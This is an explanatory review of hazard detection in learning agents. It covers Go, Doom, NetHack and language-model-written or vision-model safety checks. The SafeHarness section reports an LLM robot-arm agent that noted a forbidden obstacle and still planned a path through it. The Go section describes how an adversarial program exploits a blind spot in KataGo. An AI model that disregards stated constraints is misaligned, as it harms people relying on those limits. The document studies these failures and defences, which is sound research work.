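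### Ladders in Go

Researchers can measure the effect of a piece of knowledge more precisely in Go, because they can train a program with and without it and have the two versions play each other. One useful piece concerns a trap called a ladder.

A group of connected stones stays on the board as long as it touches at least one empty point, called a liberty. In a ladder, the attacker leaves a stone with a single liberty. The defender extends to that point, which gives the group two liberties, and the attacker fills one of them. This repeats diagonally across the board until the group reaches the edge, where it runs out of liberties and the attacker captures every stone in it. The defender escapes only if a friendly stone already lies in the path.

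Beginners at Go learn early to spot ladders, because trying to escape from one only loses more stones. A short program can also spot them by playing out the sequence, since every move is forced. Go programs have used this hand-built hazard detector as an input.

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, received the results of such ladder searches along with the positions of the stones. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and didn't receive those results. DeepMind reported that it understood ladders only much later in training, which surprised the researchers because human players learn them early. AlphaGo Zero still won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee. The two programs also differed in their networks, search and training data, so we can't tell from the match how much the ladder inputs helped.

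*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) came closer with KataGo, a program that also learns from random play. Its network receives 18 maps of the board. Three mark stones that a ladder could capture now or could have captured one or two turns ago, and a fourth marks moves that would catch the opponent in a ladder. Others mark stones with one, two or three liberties and areas that are safe whatever the opponent does.

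Wu trained a second version for about two days without any of these inputs, giving it only the stones, the recent moves and the rules. With the same amount of computation, it reached a rating of 1168 and the full version reached 1329. At that 161-point difference, the full version would win about 72% of games between them. The second version needed about 1.55 times as much training to reach a given strength.

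That factor includes more than the effect of the ladder maps, whose own share is unknown because Wu removed all the Go-specific inputs together, along with two small adjustments to how the program ends a game. The four general improvements to the learning method that he tested had factors between 1.25 and 1.60, the largest for letting the network take the whole board into account. Training the network to predict the final score and who would own each point, which is also specific to Go, had a factor of 1.65. KataGo matched the best earlier open program with roughly a fiftieth of the computation, and Wu attributes only a small part of that reduction to the Go-specific inputs.

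*Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (2014) had already found a similarly modest effect in networks that imitate human players. A network with all the designers' choices correctly predicted the next move in recorded games 36.77% of the time. Accuracy fell to 35.65% without liberty counts and to 33.45% without any of these choices. The most valuable choice was to build in the symmetry of the board, so that a position and its mirror image get matching answers. Without it, accuracy fell to 34.95%.

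### A blind spot in superhuman programs

A program that is strong on average can still have a serious weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. Their program lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save, and loses all of it at once. The attack won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Human players have since learned and used the same trick.

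The attacking program plays Go poorly and loses to amateurs. KataGo's error persisted through millions of games because strong players almost never build such rings, so its training contained few examples of them.

KataGo already had some built-in knowledge, so this isn't a simple argument for building knowledge in. Its inputs include liberty counts, but only up to three, and a large ring can have many more liberties than that when its fate is already settled. A person who knew about the weakness could write a detector for encircled rings, but hardly anyone had a reason to before 2022.

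### Ready-made perception in a 3D game

The Go inputs include both facts about the board and conclusions about danger. In *HASARD*, Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) tested agents that get better facts but have to learn for themselves what is dangerous. HASARD is a set of six tasks built on the video game Doom. The agent sees a first-person image of 160 by 120 pixels, and a cost signal counts unsafe events.

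In the first test, the agent collects weapons and carries them to a delivery zone. Carrying more than its capacity adds to the cost and slows the agent down. Tomilin and colleagues used labels from the game engine to replace the camera image with one in which each type of object has its own fixed colour. Reward rose by 21%, and the cost stayed similar.

The learning algorithm, PPOPID, holds the average cost close to a set budget, so an agent that sees hazards better will earn more reward within the same budget. The similar cost therefore doesn't mean that clearer images failed to make the agent safer. To find out how much safer it could be, researchers would have to hold the reward fixed, or lower the budget until performance suffered.

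In the second test, the agent climbs down a cave and is hurt by long falls. A drop of d units costs

0.1 · (d − 96)

health points if d is above 96, and nothing otherwise, so a drop of 196 units costs 10 points. Tomilin and colleagues added the distance to each point in the image as an extra input, and reward rose by 34%. The agent learned with ordinary PPO, which ignores costs altogether, and it earned reward for getting deeper. The result shows that depth helps an agent descend. It doesn't show that the agent fell less.

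Tomilin and colleagues didn't test a hand-built detector, though the comparison would have been easy to add. A designer could use the depth map to write a rule that blocks any step with a drop of more than 96 units, then use the cost signal to compare it with the agents that learned from penalties. The paper's two experiments also each cover only one task and use perfect labels or distances from the game engine. A robot with a camera would need a trained network to estimate both, and the network would make errors.

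### Rules against networks in NetHack

NetHack is a text-based game in which a hero explores about 50 levels of a dungeon, retrieves an amulet and returns. Death is permanent, and each new game has a new dungeon. The hero can starve, eat something poisonous, freeze in front of a monster or die in hundreds of other ways, so a list of hazards takes a lot of work to write.

*Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports on a contest designed to compare hand-written programs with neural networks. The organisers ranked the finalists by their median score over 4,096 games, in which the hero's profession varied. Hand-written programs took the first three places. The best of them, AutoAscend, had nearly three times the median score of the best entry in the neural category, and its best single game scored five times as high.

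AutoAscend handles danger through a fixed order of priorities. It explores until it sees a monster, then switches to fighting, and it interrupts the fight for emergency healing if the hero is badly hurt. Three rules cover hunger:

1. Eat fresh, safe corpses until full.
2. If there are none and the hero is hungry, eat rations from the bag.
3. If the hero is fainting, pray, but not within 500 turns of the last prayer.

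AutoAscend's developers say these rules improved its results considerably, particularly for professions that are weak in combat. But in about a third of its games, the hero had still fainted from lack of food by the end.

The team behind RAPH, the best entry in the neural category, trained a network only for fighting and wrote the rules for eating, exploring and managing equipment by hand. AutoAscend chose its moves in a fight using a hand-written score for each of 34 actions. Since both programs used hand-written rules for most other things, the gap between their results may be some evidence of how learned combat compares with hand-written combat. But different teams wrote the programs, and any difference in their exploring or eating rules would also affect the results. AutoAscend's own team suggested replacing its combat scores with a trained model.

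The most successful team with a purely neural approach, from Kakao Brain, trained each of its networks for 10 billion steps. Even these networks had human help, since the designers limited the available actions to those valid at each moment and wrote special rewards for five of the weaker professions.

Score is also an imperfect measure of survival. Some teams kept their heroes on the first level, where the monsters are weak, and some ended games early once they had enough points. AutoAscend's median score of about 5,300 was only slightly better than a beginner's, while human games that end in victory average nearly 7 million.

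Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023), in *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, tried to close the gap by training networks on games played by the winner, AutoAscend, whose code they had changed to record which of its strategies was active. Their best agent improved on the median score of earlier purely neural agents by 127% when it learned only from recordings, and by 25% when it could also practise in the game. It still fell short of AutoAscend, and they found that larger networks and more data would not be enough to catch up. The contest's organisers had put the original gap at nearly three times. Piterbarg and colleagues put it at more than four, perhaps because they left RAPH's hand-written parts out of the neural side.

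*LuckyMera* (2023), which presents a toolkit for combining rules and learning in NetHack, still called AutoAscend the best open-source player. All these results predate recent language-model agents, whose training data includes much of what has been written about the game.

### "The Bitter Lesson" and its critics

Sutton based his essay on the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, he wrote, researchers built what they knew about the problem into their systems. This helped in the short run, but progress then levelled off, and the breakthrough came from methods that made better use of more computing.

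The Go results fit this account well. If the Go-specific inputs reduce the computing needed by a factor of 1.55, a team without them can reach the same strength with 55% more computing. If the same budget buys twice as much computing every two years, it will cover the extra 55% after about 15 months. Someone who spends longer than that writing better inputs would do at least as well by waiting.

KataGo also shows that built-in knowledge need not hold a program back, since it learned with hand-built inputs and still surpassed programs that had none. A network can give an unhelpful input little weight, so the designers' errors need not limit what it learns. But a false alarm in a filter can block the best action however long the agent trains. Sutton's warning that built-in knowledge gets in the way later therefore applies more strongly to detectors that block actions than to those that only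 supply inputs.

Rules were ahead in NetHack, at least from 2021 to 2023, which is evidence against Sutton's claim. But his claim is about the long run, so a few such years don't refute it. For the same reason, his claim offers little help to a designer who has to choose a detector for a robot that ships next year.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, answered within days in an essay called "A Better Lesson". He pointed out that the networks behind the success in computer vision also contain human knowledge. Their designers built in the fact that an object is the same object wherever it appears in the picture, so the networks don't have to learn this separately for every position. Brooks also objected to the amount of data and energy that learning consumes, and doubted that computing would continue to get cheaper. The 2014 Go experiment supports his first point on a small scale, since built-in symmetry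 helped more than any hand-written input.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a related argument in 2018 about the successors of AlphaGo. Their designers supplied the rules of the game and the tree search the programs use to look ahead, so the programs learned neither from data. Marcus has since argued for hybrids of learned and symbolic parts, of which RAPH and the highway frameworks are examples.

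Part of this disagreement is about which kinds of knowledge people should build in. Sutton objects to building in the contents of a solution, such as a list of good moves, but accepts general methods such as search. A ladder detector falls between the two because it contains a Go-specific idea but finds the answer by searching. Pranger and Könighofer's risk calculation also falls between them, since people specify which states are unsafe and a program works out which actions lead there. More computing power improves this kind of detector by allowing a longer horizon or a finer model.

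### From performance to irreversible harm

Sutton's examples measure how well a system performs once it has learned, and failures during training do almost no harm. One side lost each of the 4.2 million games in KataGo's main training run, but those losses damaged nothing. In Yan and colleagues' simulation of ordinary two-lane traffic, the agent with deep Q-learning alone crashed in practically every training episode, while the one with the safe-distance filter crashed in none. More computing power would let the first agent get through its crashes sooner, but it would not reduce the damage if the cars were real.

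A simulator removes that objection, and the argument from computing then applies to any hazard the simulator reproduces. Simulation may even favour learning, because a learned part can train on a million simulated forced cut-ins, while a hand-written safe-distance rule doesn't improve with them. But the rules of Go are completely known, so the Go programs had a perfect simulator, and they still misjudged encircled rings. Their training far exceeded any person's practice, but almost none of that computing went to positions with encircled rings.

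Go and driving also differ in what should be maximised. A Go program that loses one game in 1,000 through a strange error is still excellent, because it wins the other 999. If a car makes an error in one of every 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, no number of smooth journeys makes up for it. An improvement in average reward, such as HASARD's 21%, therefore gives little information about the outcomes a hazard detector is meant to prevent.

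Rare harm is also hard to measure. If a system has no accidents in n independent test runs, its true accident rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Yan and colleagues report no collisions on the three-lane road in ordinary traffic over 1,000 episodes of up to 40 seconds. That is about 11 hours of driving, or 290 kilometres at the average speed they give. The true rate could therefore still be as high as three collisions over that distance, or roughly one every 100 kilometres.

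A proof can show that a hand-written rule prevents collisions under its assumptions, but only observation can show how often other drivers break those assumptions. To confirm that this happens in fewer than one run in a million, testers would need about three million runs without a case, the same number they would need for a learned detector.

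## Can language and vision models write or replace the detector?

Large language models might reduce the work of programming a hand-built detector or supplying examples for a learned one, because their training text describes many dangers and how to avoid them. Vision-language models, which also take in images, could apply that information to a camera picture. Designers use these models to turn a plain-language safety rule into a cost signal, write the detector's code, or evaluate the scene directly.

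### From a sentence to a cost signal

"Do not visit the lava before visiting the water" is easy to understand. As a formula, it becomes

Σₜ 1[sₜ is lava] · 1[no earlier state was water] = 0,

where 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, use this example to argue for rules in ordinary language, which the owner of a household robot could also write. They built a set of test worlds called HazardWorld and paid online workers to phrase safety rules in their own words. This produced 984 sentences for a grid with lava, water and grass, and 2,381 for a simulated robot. Some sentences set a budget, such as walking on lava at most five times. Others set a minimum distance or an order of events, such as no water after grass.

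The system learns to use the sentences as follows:

1. An agent moves at random through many maps, and a hand-written cost function records every true violation.
2. A network called the constraint interpreter trains on these records. From a sentence and the agent's current view, it predicts which cells contain the forbidden thing and how many violations the sentence allows.
3. The interpreter then stays fixed and supplies the cost signal while a policy learns the task. The policy also receives the map of forbidden cells and the number of violations so far minus the number allowed.

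If the sentence allows five steps on lava, that last number is −3 after two steps and +1 after six. The interpreter has a memory to handle rules about order, so it can start marking water once the agent has walked on grass.

Yang and colleagues tested the system with new sentences and different rewards. For example, picking up a key that had been worth 3 points now deducted 3. The system earned up to 11 times as much reward as the alternatives they tried and reduced violations by a factor of up to 1.8, although they say its absolute scores could still improve a lot.

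The method makes rules easier to state, but the designers still had to write a cost function for the rules in the training set, because the interpreter learned from that function's outputs. The agent also had to break the rules at random to produce examples.

#### Using pre-trained language models

Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models*, removed the need for true costs in training. Their detector compares two pieces of text:

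1. GPT-3.5 shortens the user's sentence to a plain statement of what it forbids.
2. A smaller language model turns that statement into a list of numbers, h_c, that represents its meaning.
3. A program describes the agent's current situation in words, using hand-written templates.
4. The smaller model turns this description into a second list, h_o.
5. The cost is 1 if the two lists point in similar directions, and 0 otherwise.

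Similarity is the cosine of the angle between the lists, (h_c · h_o) / (‖h_c‖ ‖h_o‖). The designers choose the threshold, and Lou and colleagues used 0.4 in the grid and 0.55 for a simulated robot. If the user forbids lava and the description places the agent on it, the similarity should exceed the threshold.

In a grid with randomly scattered hazards, the detector caught 98.0% of violations, and 89.8% of its alarms were real, a share that would be lower where violations are rarer. Before these tests, the smaller model had been trained on pairs of sentences so that rules forbidding the same thing got similar numbers. Without this training, the detector caught 86.6% of violations. In a grid filled with lava except for one winding path, agents broke the rule 3.2 times per episode when the sentences were shortened and 6.8 times when they were not. Asking GPT-3.5 directly whether a step broke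 the rule worked worst, and GPT-4 did better, but not as well as the full method. Both models are now old, so that comparison may no longer hold.

On some tasks, agents trained with the predicted costs broke the rules less often than agents trained with the true ones. Lou and colleagues suggest that the detector misclassified risky but permitted actions, such as walking along the edge of a cliff, as violations, and that the agent learned to stay farther from hazards. This extra margin came from errors, so designers can't set its size as they could in a rule that specifies a distance.

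People still write the templates, so the comparison can't include a hazard that no template mentions. The rules were also simpler than many in HazardWorld, since each named one kind of thing to avoid. To enforce "no water after grass", the template would have to report where the agent has been as well as what is happening now. Lou and colleagues checked the detector against the true costs, which an ordinary user wouldn't have.

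### Stating the rule exactly

A user can avoid misunderstandings by writing in a formal language. Rodriguez-Sanchez, Spiegel and colleagues (2023), in *RLang*, designed one for giving knowledge to reinforcement learning agents. A rule against stepping up into lava looks like this:

```
ActionRestriction dont_get_burned:
    if (position + [0, 1]) in lava_locations:
        Restrict up
```

The program adds one to the agent's vertical coordinate, looks up the resulting cell in a list of lava cells, and removes the action "up" if it finds a match. This check doesn't require a model to interpret the author's intent. But the rule covers only one direction, so if the author forgets the other three, the agent can still walk into lava in those directions.

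Users can also describe what an action does, what reward it brings, or part of a good policy. The software returns "unknown" for anything they leave out, and the agent learns it from experience.

The rule's author must also connect each name to the observation. In a grid, "position" can be the first two numbers of the state. For camera images, Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues let the author use a trained object classifier, which makes the detector a hybrid. People write the hazard rule and are responsible for checking it, while the software guarantees only that the rule has a definite meaning.

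A language model could spare users the formal language by translating their sentences. *LTLGuard* (2026) tests this with four small models and linear temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events. In this notation, "no water after grass" is

G(grass → G ¬water),

where G means "from now on, always" and ¬ means "not". Without extra help, the best of the four models wrote a valid formula 95.7% of the time, but only 68.5% of its formulas had the right meaning. For the weakest model, the figures were 10.0% and 7.1%. Showing the models relevant examples and restricting them to valid grammar improved the results.

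More than a quarter of the best model's formulas were valid but wrong. These are the dangerous ones, because a program will accept them. For example, if the second G is missing, the formula becomes G(grass → ¬water), which forbids only being on grass and water at the same moment. That never happens in a grid where each cell has one type of ground, so the detector would run without an error message and never raise an alarm.

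### Letting a language model write the code

A language model can also write the detector in an ordinary programming language. The detector is fixed code, which people can read and a program can test before the agent relies on it.

Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, use this for agents that learn only from recordings. Such recordings may contain no accidents because the operators stopped the robot each time it came close to one. The agent then has no examples of danger, and some recorded states that look safe would have ended in a crash if nobody had stepped in. Their method, PROCO, fills the gap as follows:

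1. People describe the task, the safety rule and the meaning of each number in the observation.
2. A language model writes a function, get_cost, that returns 1 for unsafe observations and 0 for safe ones. The instructions ask it to flag near misses as well.
3. A program runs the function on 100 unsafe samples kept for this purpose. The function has to flag all of them.
4. The program then runs it on the safe recordings, where it should flag between 10% and 30%.
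5. If either test fails, the model receives the result in words and tries again, up to ten times in all.

A second network learns from the recordings how the robot moves and predicts possible future states. The generated function labels these states, and the agent learns to avoid actions that lead to unsafe ones.

In one task, a robot had to stay more than 0.3 metres from hazards and not touch any pillars. The first draft of the detector flagged hazards within 0.30 metres and pillars within 0.45 metres, and so flagged only 2% of the safe samples. The second draft used 0.60 and 0.75 metres and flagged 40%. The third draft set the final distances at 0.45 and 0.60 metres.

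Another task had a speed limit of 2.3415 for a walking robot. The first draft set its threshold 5% below the limit and caught 98 of the 100 unsafe samples. The second draft used a 10% margin and caught 99, so the model increased the margin to 15%. The code had followed the instructions correctly each time, but it missed unsafe samples because the observation contained only the speed at the end of a step, and the robot could exceed the limit during the step and slow down again. Testing on samples exposed this problem, which a person reading the code could easily have missed.

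In both examples, two drafts failed before the model wrote a third. That is a good reason to test a first draft before using it, though it doesn't establish a general error rate. A function that catches all 100 test samples could still miss about 3% of unsafe states, by the 3/n estimate used for accident-free runs. This figure is optimistic because the model had adjusted its margins to the same 100 samples.

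Across 17 simulated tasks, adding PROCO to an existing algorithm, FISOR, cut the average cost from 10.70 to 0.60, on a scale where 1 or less counts as safe. The number of tasks with a safe result rose from 0 to 15. The average reward fell from 0.50 to 0.14, as might be expected with a detector that deliberately flags many safe states. Xue and colleagues also found that leaving out the tests or the request for caution made agents less safe. As the language model, DeepSeek R1 gave less safe results than o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

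#### Who checks the code?

PROCO checks the code against recorded data, but people have to provide the unsafe samples. *LLM-Enhanced Symbolic Control for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) uses a second language-model agent to check the code instead. The study used 60 paraphrased instructions for control problems. When nothing checked the first agent's code, many incorrect programs ran, including one that misrepresented the obstacles. With the second agent, the system blocked the programs it recognised as incorrect. A second model is cheaper than a person, but it may misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way as the first.

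Different code can produce the same behaviour. In *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (2025), a language model wrote several barrier functions for keeping a car in its lane, and the car followed the same path with each of them. This makes sense if the functions agree on where the danger begins. For example, with a lane error x and a limit w, both w − |x| and w² − x² are positive inside the lane and zero at its edges. A function with its zero in the wrong place would misclassify some states, so a checker should compare which states the functions classify as safe rather than their formulas.

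The code also needs positions as input. *Code-as-Monitor* (2024) has GPT-4o write the next step of a robot's task and the conditions that must hold during it. A separate trained model marks the relevant objects, or parts of them, in the camera images and places them in 3D space. GPT-4o then writes code that monitors whether the conditions hold. For a robot carrying a full cup, the code might compare the heights of two points on the rim. People can read the hazard rule even though no person wrote it. However, a correct rule can still give the wrong answer if a point is misplaced.

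### Letting a model judge the scene

A vision-language model can check the camera image for hazards directly, without separate detector code. Unlike a detector trained for particular objects, it needs no list of hazards in advance, so it might recognise one that the designers never thought of. The tests so far give little reason to rely on it alone.

#### Misses

*BD-HazardVLM* (Al Maruf, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL3-8B and MiniCPM-V-4.6, on 500 images of roads in Bangladesh. The models had to decide whether there was a major hazard, what it was, how soon and how severely it threatened the driver, and what the driver should do. They correctly judged whether there was a hazard in 88.0% to 89.2% of images. But 89.0% of the images contained one, so a program that always answered "yes" would have done about as well.

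The models did worse on the details. They named the right category of hazard in fewer than 40% of images. They got the timing right in 1.6% to 12.4% of images, although 80.8% had the label "latent", meaning a danger that hasn't yet become acute. InternVL3-8B had the best overall score for severity, 61.2%, but recognised none of the 58 high-severity cases.

The models were small and judged single images, without the motion a driver would see. Four undergraduates wrote the labels, each for a quarter of the images, and two of them reviewed the whole set. Timing and severity are partly matters of opinion, so the labels may account for some of the disagreement. Larger models may do better, but the benchmark shows that a model can reach respectable accuracy while failing completely on the worst hazards.

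Extra training doesn't necessarily stop a model from missing hazards. *Predicting Risks Before They Happen* (2025) trained a model to look for early signs of danger, such as the brake lights of the car in front. On a highway, the trained model recommended slowing down where the original kept its speed. At crossings with blocked views, on slippery roads and in poor visibility, it made fewer unsupported claims about danger but became worse at recognising the real risk. It often missed signs or linked them to the wrong familiar danger, and less often invented hazards.

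*Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) tested models on 40 scenes that an autonomous ship might meet at sea. Models scored badly mainly because they missed or misread the hazard, not because they chose a slightly wrong manoeuvre. Another language model did the scoring, so its errors also affect the results.

#### False alarms

*Vision and Language* (2026) used CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches text. The system compares driving video with seven descriptions of specific hazards and a general description such as "a driving hazard on the road". Its best version raises an alarm only if the general description and at least one of the specific descriptions score above their thresholds. It raised an alarm in every clip with a hazard and in 30% of the clips without one.

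A driver would therefore get a false alarm in 30% of ordinary clips. The perfect detection rate also reflects lenient scoring, because an alarm anywhere in a hazard clip counted as a success, even before the hazard appeared or after it had passed.

Models that judge written robot tasks can also be too cautious. In *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026), the language models used for comparison let no unsafe task through, and neither did the paper's own system. But the language models held back so many safe tasks that the paper calls them impractical.

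#### Delay

A braking rule takes a few multiplications, while a vision-language model runs whole images through a large network. *Observe Before You Alert* (2026) describes a system that warns drivers once per second, based on eight video frames. Each decision takes about 180 milliseconds on a powerful graphics card. If a hazard appears just after the system captures its frames, the warning can take nearly 1.2 seconds. A car at 30 m/s travels about 35 metres in that time, before the driver reacts.

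This system was trained on more than 6,000 video clips, so it is more specialised than a general model with a prompt. Its designers added a hand-written rule that blocks a direct switch from "silent" to "alert" unless the model gives "alert" a probability above 0.6. In systems like these, people still write the prompts, thresholds and rules for combining answers. They check the model's judgement on labelled images or clips beforehand, but on the road only the driver can check its warnings, and has nothing to check if the model fails to give one.

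### SafeHarness

In *SafeHarness*, Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested a language model that controls a robot arm by writing and running code. The model doesn't learn by trial and error during the task, but a check on the arm's movements works much like an action filter on a reinforcement learning agent.

The basic agent had a store of skills from earlier tasks and could call a trained policy for grasping. In each of 32 simulated tasks, it had to move an object without touching an obstacle such as a wine bottle or mug. The prompt forbade touching the obstacle, and the agent mentioned the obstacle in its written reasoning, but it usually hit it anyway. In one case, it acknowledged a wine bottle and then planned a straight path through the bottle to a carton of orange juice.

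Xu and colleagues attribute this to planning, since the agent had seen the obstacle and received the rule. Many of its skills came from scenes without obstacles, and it replayed those skills without adapting them. They also suspect that an instruction at the start of a long task loses influence as images and tool results accumulate after it.

Their harness, the software around the model, adds two components. Obstacle-aware route planning covers movement through open space:

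1. A trained segmentation model draws boxes around the target and the obstacle.
2. The language model proposes a route as a series of points.
3. A separate program rejects the route if the gripper, or anything it holds, would pass within 12 cm of the obstacle or less than 5 cm above it.
4. After a rejection, the language model proposes another route. The arm moves only once a route has passed.
5. The program checks each segment again before the arm carries it out. If the arm gets too close or stalls more than 3 cm short of a point, it stops and the model plans again from there.

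The planning starts afresh after each grasp or release, because an arm holding a bottle needs more room than an empty one.

Obstacle-aware contact execution covers the last few centimetres, where the gripper has to approach the target even if an obstacle is beside it. If the gripper would come within 2 cm of the obstacle, the harness chooses the approach direction farthest from it. If no direction leaves enough room, the harness turns the gripper so its fingers open alongside the obstacle rather than towards it.

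The next table shows the results of ten runs of each task with GPT-6 Astra as the language model. A collision means the obstacle moved more than 1 mm.

| System | Task success | No collision | Success without collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 34.4% | 62.5% | 30.9% |
| With skills and grasping policy | 50.0% | 34.4% | 18.8% |
| Same, plus contact execution | 56.9% | 49.4% | 39.4% |
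| Same, plus route planning | 74.4% | 80.0% | 64.4% |
| Same, plus both | 81.2% | 91.9% | 78.1% |

The full harness raised task success by 31.2 points and collision avoidance by 57.5 points over the same agent without it. Skills alone made the agent more successful but less safe, partly because an agent that fails early never reaches the obstacle. With GPT-5.5, the older model, the gains from the harness were smaller, at 22.6 and 43.1 points.

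The harness also did better than AEGIS, a safety filter that corrects a trained policy's movements. AEGIS averaged 67.5% task success and 68.9% collision avoidance. Such a filter can stop a movement towards the obstacle but can't choose a different route or grasp. On the longest tasks, adding AEGIS lowered the policy's success rate.

In 40 trials on a real robot arm using GPT-5.5, task success rose from 27.5% to 65.0% and collision avoidance rose from 45.0% to 82.5%, which left 7 trials with a collision.

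### Does a safety rule belong in the mechanism?

Xu and colleagues conclude that a constraint that must hold throughout a task can't depend on the agent's reasoning alone and should be built into the mechanisms through which the agent acts. Their best evidence is that, without the harness, the agent with the stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, avoided collisions in 34.4% of runs, compared with 43.8% for GPT-5.5, even though both had the rule in the prompt.

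*Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) makes a more general argument, using the example of a robot that stacks blocks according to plans written by GPT-4. A separate program approves a plan only if every move follows the rules and the plan reaches the goal. As long as this program never approves an invalid plan, the robot never carries one out, however many GPT-4 writes.

SafeHarness doesn't meet that standard. Its full version still moved the obstacle in 26 of 320 simulated runs. The route check relies on boxes from a trained model and on approximate measurements, so, like Hunt and colleagues' braking rule, it can fail when perception is wrong. In the block world, by contrast, the checker knows exactly where every block is. SafeHarness's route check also doesn't cover the grasping policy's movements near the target.

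The experiment also doesn't fully isolate the effect of the forced check, because the harness also gives the agent boxes, a way to draw routes, and the chance to try again. A useful control would offer the agent the same tools and let it decide when to use them. If that agent avoided nearly as many collisions, the extra information would explain most of the gain. If it ignored the tools as it had ignored the prompt, the case for a compulsory check would be much stronger.

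The results support taking the final decision about a known hazard away from the language model. SafeHarness does this with a hybrid detector, in which a trained model finds the obstacle and people set the 12 cm and 5 cm margins. The program applies those margins to every route, but someone still has to check whether they suit the robot and its workspace. For example, the program would reject any route between two tall obstacles 20 cm apart, even if the gripper could fit through.
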